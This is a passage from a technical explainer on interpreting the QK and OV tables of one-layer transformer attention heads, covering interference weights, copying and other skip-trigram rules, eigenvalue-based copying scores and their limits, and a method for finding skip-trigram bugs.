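Here $W$ reduces the 100 features to 20 numbers, its transpose expands them back to 100, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The product $W^\top W$ is a 100-by-100 table of effects between features, much like an OV table. Ideally each feature would affect only itself, but with 20 numbers the off-diagonal entries can't all be zero. Olah and colleagues trained the model twice from different random starting points. The useful entries were positive both times, but the interference weights in one model were unrelated to those in the other.

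In this toy model the interference weights are mostly small, so a size threshold would remove most of them. A threshold works less well in real models. The team knew from earlier work that useful and useless weights overlapped in size in a one-layer language model, so it built a second toy model with a more complicated pattern of useful effects among 128 features, compressed into 16 numbers. The weights in this second model did overlap in size.

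The most direct test of an entry is to remove it and see whether the loss, the prediction error that training minimises, goes up. This is too expensive for every entry of a large model, so Olah and colleagues tried four cheaper filters:

- the size of the entry
- its expected attribution, meaning its average effect on its target over the data
- a version of expected attribution that gives more weight to effects on strongly active targets
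- the frequency with which the entry has any effect

They counted an entry as real if removing it raised the loss by more than 0.0001. They first calculated the share of real entries each filter recovered, but decided this was the wrong metric because losing a minor entry matters much less than losing an important one. The results looked much more promising when they measured how much of the loss reduction the recovered entries accounted for, which suggests the filters mostly miss real entries of little importance. They called the whole note very preliminary.

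A year later, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for interference in a trained transformer. It has one layer with four heads and an MLP, and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They multiplied its 2.9 million parameters out into 331 million entries, including the QK and OV tables, and estimated the "effectiveness" of each entry, which is how much it changes the model's predicted probabilities on real text. For an OV entry $w$, this is

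$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, w^2\, \mathbb{E}\!\left[a^2\, p\,(1-p)\right]$$

where $a$ is the attention weight of the source token (summed if it occurs more than once), $p$ is the model's probability for the output token, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the text. The formula explains how a large entry can be almost irrelevant. If an output typically has a probability of 0.0001 when the head attends to the source, its entry must be 30 times as large to be as effective as the entry of an output with a probability of 0.1.

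The clearest reported case of interference is in the direct path. The largest entry for the token "IN" raises the logit of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This entry's effectiveness is about a thousandth of that of the most effective entries for "IN", which favour upper-case continuations such as "T" and "E".

Effectiveness was also a much better guide than size to which entries the model could do without. Removing the least effective 70% of entries raised the loss by about 0.01, from 3.38, while removing the smallest 70% raised it far more. But effectiveness measures only how much an entry changes the predictions, not whether it improves them. Turner and colleagues found helpful and harmful entries mixed together among those of middling effectiveness.

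Telling them apart requires knowing how often the output token actually comes next. Suppose a rule adds 1 to a token's logit, raising its probability from 0.37% to 1%. By the formula Turner and colleagues derive for the change in loss, the rule lowers the loss if the token comes next in more than 0.63% of the cases where the rule applies.

The toy model has no QK or OV tables, so applying its result to them was originally an inference. The 2026 measurements cover both tables, but they come from a model with an MLP layer and a much smaller vocabulary. Applying them to the attention-only models of 2021 is therefore still an extrapolation, though it seems fairly safe to me.

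 Their heads are the same size and have to fit 12 times as many tokens through 64 numbers, which should make interference worse.

Interference is not always harmful. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) finds that in small networks that compress and reconstruct their input, overlap between features that tend to occur together can reinforce the right answer. Many tokens occur together in text, so an entry that compression forced on a head may still improve its predictions. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) treats how to separate intended connections from interference as an open question.

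Another way to thin out a table is to learn which entries to remove. *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* describes a mask trained to remove pairs of query and key features that don't affect the attention pattern. The same idea could work for pairs of tokens, although a mask for a full-size table would need 2.5 billion entries.

### Curated examples and complete lists

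Elhage and colleagues describe the examples in their paper as a "curated tour". They chose source tokens that showed interesting behaviour, listed the top destinations and outputs for each, and marked any entries they skipped with an ellipsis. They also published uncurated lists of the largest entries in several models.

The curated examples show that heads contain recognisable rules, but not how common those rules are. The longer lists are better evidence because they also include the entries that make no sense. Schoeninger went through the list for a twelve-head model and could see what kinds of token some heads respond to, such as conjunctions and commas, but found it hard to tell exactly why one token influenced another.

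Even an unedited list of the largest entries is not a representative sample. The 2021 formula selects sources by their single most extreme entries, so a head that works mainly through thousands of moderate entries would be judged by a few outliers. A better way to estimate what share of a head's rules make sense is to draw source tokens at random, in proportion to how often they occur in text, and judge the top entries for each.

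A short list may also leave out much of what a model does. Turner and colleagues estimated from a random sample of entries that the most helpful 2.4% account for 90% of the total benefit. That is about 8 million entries in their tiny model, and reaching 99% would take about 45 million.

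## The kinds of rules found in trained heads

The rules near the top of a ranked list fall into a few kinds. Most of the examples below come from *Attention heads dump (n_head=12, d_head=64 (a))*, one of Transformer Circuits Thread's uncurated lists from 2021. It covers a one-layer model with twelve heads and shows, for each source token, twenty destinations that strongly favour the source and the twenty outputs that the source raises most. The numbers in brackets are OV entries with each source's mean subtracted.

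### Copying

The most common kind of rule makes a token that has already occurred more likely to occur again. In a typical row, the one for *container*, the strongest output is *container* itself (7.10), followed by the same word without a leading space (5.34) and with a capital letter (5.33). The top destinations include an equals sign, an opening bracket, *if* and *assert*, after which a name may well come next in a computer program. One of the rules is therefore "container … = → container", where the source is *container*, the destination is the equals sign, and the output is *container*.

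Elhage and colleagues found that most heads in their one-layer models use much of their capacity for rules like this. The OV table makes a token raise its own logit and, less strongly, the logits of similar tokens. The QK table keeps the head from raising *container* everywhere, because a destination token attends mainly to source tokens that could plausibly follow it.

Copying is a primitive form of in-context learning, which means adapting to the text at hand without changing the weights. A bigram model makes the same prediction after an equals sign in every program, but the rule above makes *container* more likely only in programs that have already used the name. Copying is primitive because the text can only trigger rules that the head learned in training.

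The copying that Elhage and colleagues describe takes three forms. Here *b′* is a close variant of *b*, and *ab* is a single token that spells out *a* followed by *b*:

- *b … a → b*, as in "container … = → container"
- *b … a → b′*, as in "card … = → cards" (5.51)
- *ab … a → b*, as in " Ralph … R → alph"

Heads can copy typography too. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Attention heads dump (n_head=32, d_head=128)* covers a larger one-layer model, whose first head deals mostly with punctuation. When the current token is *didn*, an apostrophe is almost certain to follow, and the head makes it more likely to match the style, curly or straight, of an apostrophe earlier in the text. An earlier en dash makes another en dash more likely, along with *colour*, *favour*, *centre* and *grey*, while a closing quotation mark placed before the full stop makes *behaviour* more likely. Both punctuation habits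 are common in British publishing, so the head has linked them to British spelling.

The entries in this head are very large. The entry for the curly apostrophe, for example, is 65.81. If the head gave its full attention to the source token, the model would predict the apostrophe with near certainty, so probably either the head gives such tokens little attention or the normalisation before the unembedding shrinks its output. In either case, these entries are not comparable with those of the twelve-head model.

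### Words that the tokeniser splits

The " Ralph" rule exists because the tokeniser splits the name into "R" and "alph" when no space precedes it. When the current token is "R", a head can attend back to " Ralph" and raise the logit of "alph". Elhage and colleagues found heads that partly specialise in completing words this way.

They also note that this resembles what two heads do together in a deeper model. As Quanta Magazine explains, a head in the first layer can attach information about the previous word to each word. A head in the second layer, called an induction head, then looks for a word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current word, and copies it. After "Doctor Gigamuru … Doctor", it copies *Gigamuru*, the invented name that a one-layer model fails to predict.

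A one-layer model can't attach information about the preceding token to each position. A head can still use an earlier " Ralph" to predict "alph" after "R", because that single token covers both pieces. But the head has to learn the spelling of each such word from the training text, whereas an induction head can continue a sequence that wasn't in that text.

Often the earlier word was split as well, so the source is also a fragment. In the rule "haser … P → haser" (5.39), the word is *Phaser*. The fragment "arly" has "C", "M", "Ch" and "K" among its top destinations, which would give *Carly*, *Marly*, *Charly* and *Karly*. If a text mentions *Carly*, the head will also raise the logit of "arly" after "M" because, unlike an induction head, it has no record of which token came before "arly" the first time.

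The destinations can be even less specific. For the source "ambda", the end of *lambda*, 19 of the 20 listed destinations end in *l*, including "Al", "il" and "pal". The head seems to have learned something about the last letter of a token, although the model receives token numbers, not letters.

The tokeniser splits some characters into bytes. The letter Ö, for example, becomes two bytes, C3 and 96 in hexadecimal. One row has byte 96 as its source, byte C3 among its top destinations and byte 96 as its top output (4.32). If a text already contains an Ö, this rule makes a second one more likely once its first byte, C3, has appeared. The same source also raises "HOSTS" (2.22), which has no obvious connection to it and could be interference of the sort described in the previous section.

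### Pairs, phrases and topics

The first head of the twelve-head model mainly completes pairs. For most of its listed sources, the top destinations are *and*, *or*, the ampersand and the comma, and the top output is a natural partner for the source:

| Source | Destination | Output | OV entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| back | and | forth | 3.81 |
| up | and | down | 3.71 |
| eating | and | drinking | 3.42 |
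| wear | and | tear | 2.97 |
| increase | or | decrease | 2.93 |
| cause | and | effect | 2.74 |

The outputs usually match the source's grammatical form. *Eat* raises *drink* (2.96), and *eating* raises *drinking*. The fragment "ing" alone raises *sorting*, *drinking* and *selling*, so a verb that the tokeniser has split can still lead to another verb in the same form. The rule for "back and forth" applies at any distance unless the head's position terms reduce the attention, although in ordinary English only *and* separates the two words.

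Other rules complete a set phrase, like "keep … in → mind". In "prevent … from → happening" (2.08), *from* is by far the strongest destination for *prevent*. The source, *prevent*, makes *happening* a good guess, since almost anything could follow *from* alone.

Topic rules are looser. *Win* raises *victory* (4.35), *champion* (3.19) and *tournament* (3.08) as well as itself and its variants. *Plant* raises *soil* (4.11), *garden* (3.55) and *seeds* (3.41). Both sources belong to a head whose top destinations are mostly program symbols, so one of its rules is "plant … = → soil". This looks odd as English but would make sense in a gardening program, where another variable name could follow the equals sign.

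A source can also indicate a particular name. Elhage and colleagues give the example "Israel … K → nes", where the source is *Israel*, the destination is "K" and the output is "nes". The destination and output together begin *Knesset*, the name of Israel's parliament. Many words start with K, and an earlier *Israel* makes this one more likely.

A few heads have rules for numbers. In Transformer Circuits Thread's twelve-head list, the source "161" raises "162" (3.53), "163" (3.39) and "161" itself (3.35), mostly after a full stop and a closing quotation mark. Footnote numbers would fit this pattern, since they often come right after a quotation and increase through a text. However, the head does not always rank the next number first. Its top output for "59" is "61", slightly ahead of "60".

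### Code, markup and indentation

Programs and marked-up documents repeat fixed patterns more strictly than prose does, and the heads have learned many of them:

| Source | Destination | Output | OV entry | Where the pattern occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| msgid | line break | msgstr | 8.70 | Translation files, which list a message and then its translation |
| twitter | slash | status | 3.15 | Web addresses of individual posts |
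| left | backslash | right | 2.77 | LaTeX formulas, where `\left` opens a bracket and `\right` closes it |
| HH | colon | ss | 2.53 | Time formats such as HH:mm:ss |

The last rule shows a limit of the format. In "HH:mm:ss", the first colon should lead to "mm" and the second to "ss". Both colons are the same token, so apart from position, HH affects the prediction in the same way after each. The head favours "ss" over "mm" (1.37) in both places, and something else in the model has to correct the prediction after the first colon.

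Some markup rules only copy an earlier token. Elhage and colleagues report a rule that repeats *lambda* after a dollar sign and a backslash, which is how LaTeX writes the Greek letter at the start of a formula. Another repeats *nbsp* after an ampersand, as in the HTML code for a space where a line must not break.

Indentation works as a source because the tokeniser merges runs of spaces. In Transformer Circuits Thread's 32-head list, a blank line followed by three spaces is a single token. As a source, it raises the same token as an output (58.34) and also the version with seven spaces (40.56), for example after a colon. Three and seven probably correspond to the usual indents of four and eight, since the last space belongs to the word that follows. One token therefore shows how deeply a program is indented. If every space were a separate token, a head would have to count them, which no single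 skip-trigram could do.

### How to decode an obscure rule

The tokeniser therefore determines which rules are possible. The rule "left … \ → right" depends on the backslash being a separate token. Elhage and colleagues note that a LaTeX command has to follow such a backslash, which narrows the options considerably. If the tokeniser had a single token for `\right`, the rule would not apply, and the model would have to predict the whole command from the preceding tokens. This also makes rule lists from models with different tokenisers hard to compare.

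It also means that a strange-looking rule may just be a familiar word in pieces. It helps to proceed in this order:

1. Join the destination and the output exactly as written, including any spaces. "K" and "nes" give "Knes".
2. Look at the source's other top outputs and destinations. The fragment "izard" could come from *lizard* or *wizard*, but it also raises *turtle*, *snake* and *fish*.
3. Type the pieces into a search engine and look at the suggested completions, a trick that Elhage and colleagues recommend for rules that depend on specialist knowledge.

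The second step sometimes shows that a source has two meanings. The fragment "uid" has " Dr" and " Fl" among its top destinations, which suggests *Druid* and *Fluid*. It also raises the logits of *users*, *userid* and "gid", which fit its other meaning, a user's ID number on a computer. All these effects share one OV row, so "uid" in a story about a Druid also slightly raises the logits of words about user accounts.

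Some rules are hard to interpret. For example, "onia … < → ik" (2.70) may reflect a pattern in a small part of the training text, or it may be interference. A reader who can't explain a rule should search the training data for its three tokens before concluding that the rule is meaningless.

### How training produces these rules

Nobody programs these associations into a head. Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, worked out mathematically how they first form. Their theory covers attention-only transformers that start with weights at or near zero, and it approximates the weights early in training by combining three statistics of the training text:

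- The bigram statistic measures how often one token directly follows another. For tokens $i$ and $j$ it is $B_{ij} = P(i)\,P(j \mid i) - P(i)/V$, where $V$ is the vocabulary size. The subtracted part is what the first part would be if every token were equally likely to come next.
- The interchangeability statistic, $\Sigma = B^\top B$, is high for two common tokens that tend to follow the same tokens. In children's stories, *happy* is interchangeable with *sad* and *excited*.
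- The context statistic, $\Phi_{ij}$, measures how often token $j$ occurs anywhere earlier in the text when $i$ comes next, relative to an average for $j$. For *fish*, the earlier tokens include *pond*, *lake* and *water*.

In a one-layer model, the early OV entry for source $a$ and output $c$ is then proportional to

$$\sum_j \Phi_{ja}\,\Sigma_{jc}$$

The sum runs over every token $j$ that might come after $a$, and weights the context statistic of $a$ and $j$ by how interchangeable $j$ is with $c$. Suppose the context statistic for *pond* is 3 with *fish* and 0 with every other token, and *fish* has an interchangeability of 1 with itself and 0.5 with *frog*. The row for *pond* then gets 3 for *fish* and 1.5 for *frog*. Topic rules arise in this way. The same formula produces copying, because a word that has occurred once tends to occur again, which makes its context statistic with itself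 high, and every token is interchangeable with itself.

In the theory, the QK table grows from the same quantities. At each place in the training text, every earlier token gets a score for how much its OV row favours the token that follows the current one. These scores are centred, assigned to the current token and averaged over the text. If *mind* often follows *in* when *keep* occurred earlier, and the OV row of *keep* favours *mind*, then the head learns to attend from *in* to *keep*. This would also explain why heads copy a token mainly to places where it fits.

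The formulas also imply that the model learns bigrams first, then the effects of sources, and selective attention last. After five training steps at a learning rate of 0.005, the factor that multiplies the bigram term is 0.025, the factor for the value weights is 0.00025, and the factor for the attention weights is about 0.00000002. This order makes sense because attending to *keep* is useless until *keep* affects the logits.

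Im and colleagues tested the theory on an attention-only model with three layers rather than one. They trained it on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, with a vocabulary of the 3,000 most common words. They compared the learned weights with the predicted ones by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights are proportional. At a learning rate of 0.005, the similarity stayed above 0.998 throughout 100 epochs, or passes through the data. At a rate ten times higher, it was at least 0.9 for all the weights after 30 epochs and above 0.7 after 100.

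This is much better than the theorem guarantees. For a model of this size, the guarantee covers only about five steps of the approximation at the lower rate and none at the higher one. But the model had not learned very much. Its loss fell from 8.00, equivalent to guessing uniformly among 3,000 words, to 5.35, equivalent to guessing among about 210.

This model also differs greatly from the 2021 heads. Its three layers matter less than it might seem, because the theorem gives every layer the same early form. But the model has a full vocabulary-by-vocabulary matrix, whereas a 2021 head must pass everything through 64 numbers, and the model has no separate heads that could take on different tasks. The theory can therefore explain why *pond* comes to raise *fish*, but not why one head specialises in pairs joined by *and* while another handles split words. The model's whole-word vocabulary also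 rules out fragment rules such as "haser … P → haser" in this test, although the same statistics could in principle produce them.

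## Measuring how much a head copies

Copying is the most common kind of rule near the top of the lists, but an OV table has 2.5 billion entries, too many for anyone to read. To say that a head mostly copies, we need a summary of the whole table. Elhage and colleagues compared several summaries and found none that was clearly right.

### The diagonal and the top k

The simplest summary uses the diagonal of the OV table, where the source and output are the same token. The diagonal entry for *container*, for example, was 7.10. Each entry takes 64 multiplications, so computing the whole diagonal takes no more work than computing a single row of the table. Dividing the sum of the diagonal, called the trace, by the vocabulary size gives the average effect of a token on itself. In the 2021 models, the diagonal entries are strongly skewed toward positive values.

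As with the ranked lists, the table should be centred first, because otherwise a head that raises every logit equally would seem to copy. An average weighted by token frequency is again more informative than an unweighted one.

A token with a positive diagonal entry may still raise another token more than itself, for example by adding 1 to its own logit and 5 to the other's. A further test is to measure how often a token is the one it raises most, or among the *k* tokens it raises most. Setting *k* to 5 or 10 allows for variants, such as a capitalised form, that rank above the token itself. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) uses a top-5 version of this test on heads in larger models. The test needs a full row for each token, so it is easiest to run on a random sample of tokens.

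The test can also detect heads that do the opposite of copying. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) studies a head in GPT-2 Small that lowers the logits of tokens it attends to. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, the token itself is among the ten that the head lowers most, compared with about 0.02% expected by chance. On real text, when the head attended strongly to a source token, that token was among the ten most suppressed in 78.24% of cases. The two figures are close, which is good evidence that the table describes what this head does when it runs.

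### What a positive eigenvalue means

Elhage and colleagues settled on a different summary, based on eigenvalues. An eigenvector of the OV table is a mixture of source tokens whose combined effect on the logits is the same mixture multiplied by a number, the eigenvalue. If the eigenvalue is positive, the tokens in the mixture reinforce one another.

Suppose a head responds only to whether a noun is singular or plural:

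| Source ↓ / output → | cat | dog | cats | dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| dog | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| cats | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| dogs | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

The mixture (1, 1, −1, −1), which is the two singular rows minus the two plural rows, gives (4, 4, −4, −4). This is four times the original mixture, so 4 is an eigenvalue. The other three eigenvalues are zero. A text can't contain a negative amount of a word, but the negative amounts describe a contrast between two groups, each of which raises its own members and lowers the other's. Elhage and colleagues expect most eigenvectors to have this form. The groups can be as broad as all plural words or as narrow as the different spellings of a single word.

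Eigenvalues and the diagonal are linked by a standard identity. For an OV table $M$,

$$\sum_i \lambda_i = \mathrm{tr}(M) = \sum_a M_{aa}$$

In the example, both sums are 4. In a full-size table, if the average token adds 1 to its own logit, the eigenvalues sum to 50,000. At most 64 of them are nonzero, so these average about 780. An eigenvalue therefore can't be read as a logit change and compared with an entry in the table.

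The 64-by-64 shortcut described earlier gives these eigenvalues, and it takes only a few lines to show why. In the layout with outputs in rows, the table is $AB$, with $A = W_U W_O$ and $B = W_V W_E$. If $ABx = \lambda x$ and $\lambda$ is not zero, multiplying both sides by $B$ gives

$$BA\,(Bx) = \lambda\,(Bx)$$

and $Bx$ cannot be zero, because then $\lambda x$ would be zero too. So every nonzero eigenvalue of the table is also an eigenvalue of

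$$BA = W_V W_E W_U W_O$$

The product $W_E W_U$ is the same for all heads, so it only needs to be computed once. Leaving it out of the eigenvalue calculation gives the eigenvalues of $W_O W_V$ alone, which measure copying within the residual stream. This can differ from copying between tokens, because the embedding and unembedding can represent the same token by different vectors.

### The copying score and its baseline

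Some eigenvalues are complex numbers. They come in pairs, $a + bi$ and $a - bi$, and indicate that the head rotates a mixture into a different one instead of just scaling it. The usual copying score takes them into account:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|}$$

The imaginary parts cancel in the numerator but still count toward the magnitudes in the denominator. If the eigenvalues are 3, 1, $2i$ and $-2i$, the score is 4/8, or 0.5. The score is 1 if all of a head's eigenvalues are positive and −1 if they are all negative.

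A random matrix should score about zero, since positive and negative eigenvalues are equally likely and many are complex. Elhage and colleagues checked this on the OV tables of their untrained models and found roughly the distribution expected of a matrix with random normal entries. For such a matrix, the score typically differs from zero by about 1.5 divided by the number of eigenvalues. This is about 0.02 for a 64-by-64 matrix, so a score of 0.2 would be very unlikely by chance.

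After training, 10 of the 12 heads in the 2021 model were copying significantly by this measure. The team's reading of the tables by hand agreed with this result. That is reassuring, but the two checks are not fully independent, because large entries strongly influence both. The score is still in use. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026), which studies the eigenvalues of attention scores in GPT-2 and other models, includes copying on the OV side as a control.

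### A perfect score without copying

A high score does not guarantee that every token raises itself. Consider a table with two tokens:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 4 \\ -2 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The trace is 4 and the determinant is 3, so the eigenvalues are 1 and 3 and the copying score is 1, the maximum. But when the head attends to the first token, it lowers that token's logit by 1 and raises the second token's by 4. It makes the second token more likely than the first whichever one it attends to.

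This can happen because the eigenvectors, (1, −1) and (1, −2), point in similar directions. The first token by itself is twice the first mixture minus the second. The head leaves the first mixture unchanged and triples the second, which gives

$$2\,(1, -1) - 3\,(1, -2) = (-1, 4)$$

The subtracted part grows until it outweighs the rest. If the table were symmetric, its eigenvectors would be at right angles and every diagonal entry would be a weighted average of the eigenvalues, so positive eigenvalues would guarantee a positive diagonal. The table above is a counterexample to the claim in *Coinductive guide to inductive transformer heads* (2023) that an OV matrix with real, positive eigenvalues must be symmetric.

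Centring fixes this particular example. Subtracting each row's mean and then each column's mean leaves (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), so relative to the head's constant bias both tokens do raise themselves. But centring doesn't help in general. The following table has three tokens, and all of its rows and columns already sum to zero:

$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & 3 & -2 \\ -1 & 2 & -1 \\ 2 & -5 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

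Its eigenvalues are 0, 1 and 3, and the first token still lowers its own logit.

A head in a trained model can also copy overall but suppress a particular token. *An induction head in disguise*, a forum post, examines a small character-level transformer trained on Nietzsche. One of the model's 24 heads has a copying score of 0.615, and the next highest score is 0.35. The head raises the logit of an opening bracket when it attends to one, but lowers the logit of a closing bracket when it attends to one. This is a milder case than the two-token table because the head's copying score isn't perfect.

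Positive eigenvalues guarantee a positive trace, so on average a token raises its own logit. Elhage and colleagues call this "copying on average" and regard the score as strong evidence of copying, but not proof. I would use the score to sort the heads, then check the diagonal and the top-*k* share before saying that a head copies. Saying that it copies *container* requires looking up the entry for *container*.

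### What a low score can hide

A score near zero is even harder to interpret, because a head with sensible rules can get one. Suppose a head's only rule is that *wear* adds 3 to the logit of *tear*. All the eigenvalues of its table are zero, so the score is 0/0. The same is true of any set of rules that never leads from a token back to itself, such as a chain from "161" to "162" to "163", because eigenvalues reflect only effects that return to the tokens they came from. A head that completes pairs like "back and forth" can therefore be useful and consistent without having a high copying score.

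If a head maps opposites to each other, so that *hot* adds 1 to *cold* and *cold* adds 1 to *hot*, the eigenvalues are 1 and −1, and the score is again zero. The head preserves the sum of the two words, which has eigenvalue 1, and reverses their difference, which has eigenvalue −1. *Antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models* looked for such heads in 13 models using 54 pairs of opposites, and found likely examples in 11. The best head in Pythia-1b, a one-billion-parameter model, ranked the opposite first among the listed words for just over 60% of them. Its largest eigenvalues were negative and almost real, as the two-word example would suggest. Manipulating the corresponding directions to test this explanation gave inconclusive results.

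Negative eigenvalues can also indicate suppression. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) describes heads whose OV matrices look like a negative identity matrix, so each head outputs roughly the negative of its source. The diagonal distinguishes the two cases because it is strongly negative for these heads and zero for *hot* and *cold*.

Measures based on single tokens have the opposite weakness, since they can miss more general kinds of copying. In models slightly larger than those of the 2021 paper, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps the model choose pronouns and conjugate verbs. The singular–plural table above is a simple version of this. Its copying score is 1, but *cat* raises *dog* exactly as much as itself, so in a vocabulary with thousands of singular nouns, *cat*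 would rarely be among the ten tokens it raises most. The score shows that the head copies something, but not whether it copies the word or only its grammatical number. Other heads copy meaning. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* reports that disabling one set of heads in Llama-2-7b quickly damages translation and synonym tasks while leaving exact token copying intact.

### Eigenvalues in a two-head model

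Adhikari applied the same analysis to the one-layer model trained to find the unrepeated name. The vocabulary has eight tokens and the heads have dimension 4, so each head's OV matrix has at most four nonzero eigenvalues. The first head's are all positive, which gives it a score of 1, and Adhikari concludes that it copies. The second head scores 0.55. Half of its eigenvalues are positive and half are complex with negative real parts, which Adhikari interprets as copying the attended name while subtracting from the other.

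The result for the first head is fairly convincing because four positive eigenvalues would be unusual by chance. The score of 0.55 is weaker evidence than it would be in a larger model, since a random matrix with only four eigenvalues can easily score 0.3 or 0.4 in either direction. Most of the support for the interpretation of the second head comes from Adhikari's separate measurements of what each head writes to the residual stream.

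Adhikari also computed scores for the QK matrices: −0.06 for the first head and −0.65 for the second, whose largest negative eigenvalue is about −17.5. A negative eigenvalue means that a group of tokens gives low attention scores to its own members. Adhikari describes the second head's attention as inhibitory. I think these numbers are much harder to use. The model is trained to predict only at a fixed marker near the end of the sequence, so only the queries from that marker matter, but the eigenvalues summarise the matrix for every possible query. Adding a constant to a row of a QK table can also change its eigenvalues without changing the attention.

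### Singular vectors and clusters

To summarise rules that lead from one group of tokens to a different one, we can use the singular value decomposition, which writes the table as a sum of simple patterns:

$$M = \sum_{k=1}^{64} \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top$$

Each term pairs a mixture of sources, $u_k$, with a mixture of outputs, $v_k$, and the singular value $\sigma_k$ gives the strength of the pairing. The two mixtures can differ, so the rule from *wear* to *tear* now appears, with a singular value of 3. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) turns singular vectors into lists of tokens to investigate what particular heads do. As with eigenvalues, one can compute the decomposition from the two narrow factors without building the table.

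The lists can be misleading. Suppose a head has two equally strong rules, from *container* to *container* and from *wear* to *tear*. The decomposition may list them separately, but it is just as valid to list a mixture of *container* and *wear* that raises both *container* and *tear*, along with a second pattern for the difference. When singular values are close but not equal, small changes in the weights can switch the decomposition between such versions. The decomposition also gives at most 64 patterns per head, all at right angles to one another, and there is no reason to expect that arrangement from a head that passes thousands of rules through 64 numbers.

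Clustering can also shorten a table by grouping tokens with similar rows. *The self hating attention head* does this with a token-by-token table of attention scores for a head in GPT-2. Many clustering methods put each token in exactly one group, which is a drawback for a fragment like "uid" that belongs with both *Druid* and user accounts.

In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) instead look for clusters in a head's activity on real text. They collect the token pairs for which the head has the largest output, and use principal component analysis to plot the queries, keys and outputs along the directions in which they vary most. For one head in Claude Haiku 3.5, the plots separated three behaviours: linking the two halves of a year such as 1776, linking the pieces of a long word, and linking line breaks. For another head, the plots showed a single cloud. Luger and colleagues use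 the method to generate hypotheses, not to test them, because the directions with the most variation may not be the ones that affect attention. Even the first head's clear clusters did not show that it attends strongly for the years from 1000 to 1986 and then stops. The team found this only by trying one year after another in the same prompt.

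## Finding wrong combinations such as "keep … in bay"

The copying score and similar summaries describe a head's rules in bulk, but they don't show whether the rules are right. Some rules are wrong in a predictable way. A head that makes *mind* more likely after "keep … in" and *bay* more likely after "keep … at" also raises the logit of *bay* after "keep … in" and of *mind* after "keep … at". Elhage and colleagues call these rules skip-trigram "bugs" and found them frequently. The two tables show why a model would favour "keep the deadline in bay", which is hard to see from its outputs alone.

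### Why one head mixes up the two phrases

Elhage and colleagues compare a source token's effect on an output's logit, the attention weight times the OV entry, to a function of the form

$$f(a,b,c) = f_1(a,b)\, f_2(a,c)$$

where $a$ is the source, $b$ the destination and $c$ the output. The first factor comes from the QK table and the second from the OV table. Neither involves both $b$ and $c$, so there is nowhere to store the fact that *in* goes with *mind* and *at* goes with *bay*.

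The six-token head treats *in* and *at* alike, so it adds the same amount in all four cases:

| | mind | bay |
|---|---|---|
| keep … in | 2.84 | 2.84 |
| keep … at | 2.84 | 2.84 |

In a trained head the four numbers would differ, but the rows would still be proportional. Suppose *keep* gets a weight of 0.8 from *in* and 0.4 from *at*, and its OV entries are 3 for *mind* and 2 for *bay*:

| | mind | bay |
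|---|---|---|
| keep … in | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| keep … at | 1.2 | 0.8 |

Any three of these cells determine the fourth, because 2.4 × 0.8 equals 1.6 × 1.2. No choice of weights makes "in mind" and "at bay" large while leaving the other two at zero.

The head must also raise the logits of the wrong phrases, but it doesn't have to raise their *probability*, although Elhage and colleagues say it must. If *mind* has a probability of 30% and *bay* 0.1%, adding 3 to the logit of *mind* and 1 to that of *bay* lowers the probability of *bay* to 0.04%, because *mind* gains so much more.

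It is more exact to compare the two outputs with each other. Let $A_b$ be the attention weight that *keep* gets from destination $b$, and $O_c$ its OV entry for output $c$. Then *keep* changes the log-odds of *mind* against *bay*, meaning the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, by

$$A_b\,(O_{\text{mind}} - O_{\text{bay}})$$

The attention weight is never negative, and the bracket is the same for every destination. *Keep* can therefore favour *mind* over *bay* after both *in* and *at*, or *bay* over *mind* after both, or neither. It can't favour *mind* after *in* and *bay* after *at*, which is what English requires. (This applies only to the contribution of *keep* itself. Attending to *keep* also takes attention away from other tokens, which can change the total.)

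Rules that share a source but need different outputs after different destinations are OV-incoherent. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) uses a toy task made of such rules and notes that a single head cannot implement both "0 … 1 → 4" and "0 … 2 → 5", although two heads can, by cancelling each other's output where necessary. Most copying rules avoid the problem. For example, the source *container* should make the output *container* more likely after an equals sign, an opening bracket or *if*, so every combination of destination and output is sensible.

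### Published cases

Elhage and colleagues list several bugs, which they describe as slightly cherry-picked to be interesting but very common in the weights. One involves QCanvas, a class in the popular programming library Qt that deals with pixmaps, which are images stored as grids of pixels. Another, "Lloyd … Catherine", has *Lloyd* as its source and *Catherine* as its continuation, and probably refers to Catherine Lloyd Burns.

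Bugs can produce non-words as well as odd phrases. Suppose the tokeniser splits *Lloyd* into "L" and "loyd", and *Catherine* into "C" and "atherine". When the source is an earlier *Lloyd*, the wanted rules are "Lloyd … L → loyd" and "Lloyd … C → atherine". A head that has both also boosts "Lloyd … C → loyd" and "Lloyd … L → atherine", which spell "Cloyd" and "Latherine".

The fragment "uid" leads to a similar error because it can refer to a user account or end the word *Druid*. The head raises the probability of "gid", which is also used with user accounts, even after the "Dr" of *Druid*, which would produce "Drgid".

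### A search procedure

Both the wanted and the unwanted rules have large entries in the tables, so a search for bugs also needs the training text. For each source token, one can proceed as follows:

1. Pair its ten strongest destinations with its ten strongest outputs, as in the search for the ranked list.
2. For each of these hundred candidates, count the places in the training text where the destination is the current token and the source occurred shortly before, and how often the output comes next.
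3. Compare this rate with the output's rate after the same destination when the source is absent. If the source raises the rate, the rule is a wanted one.
4. Mark a candidate as a bug if the source does not raise the rate, but the destination and the output each belong to a wanted rule with the same source.

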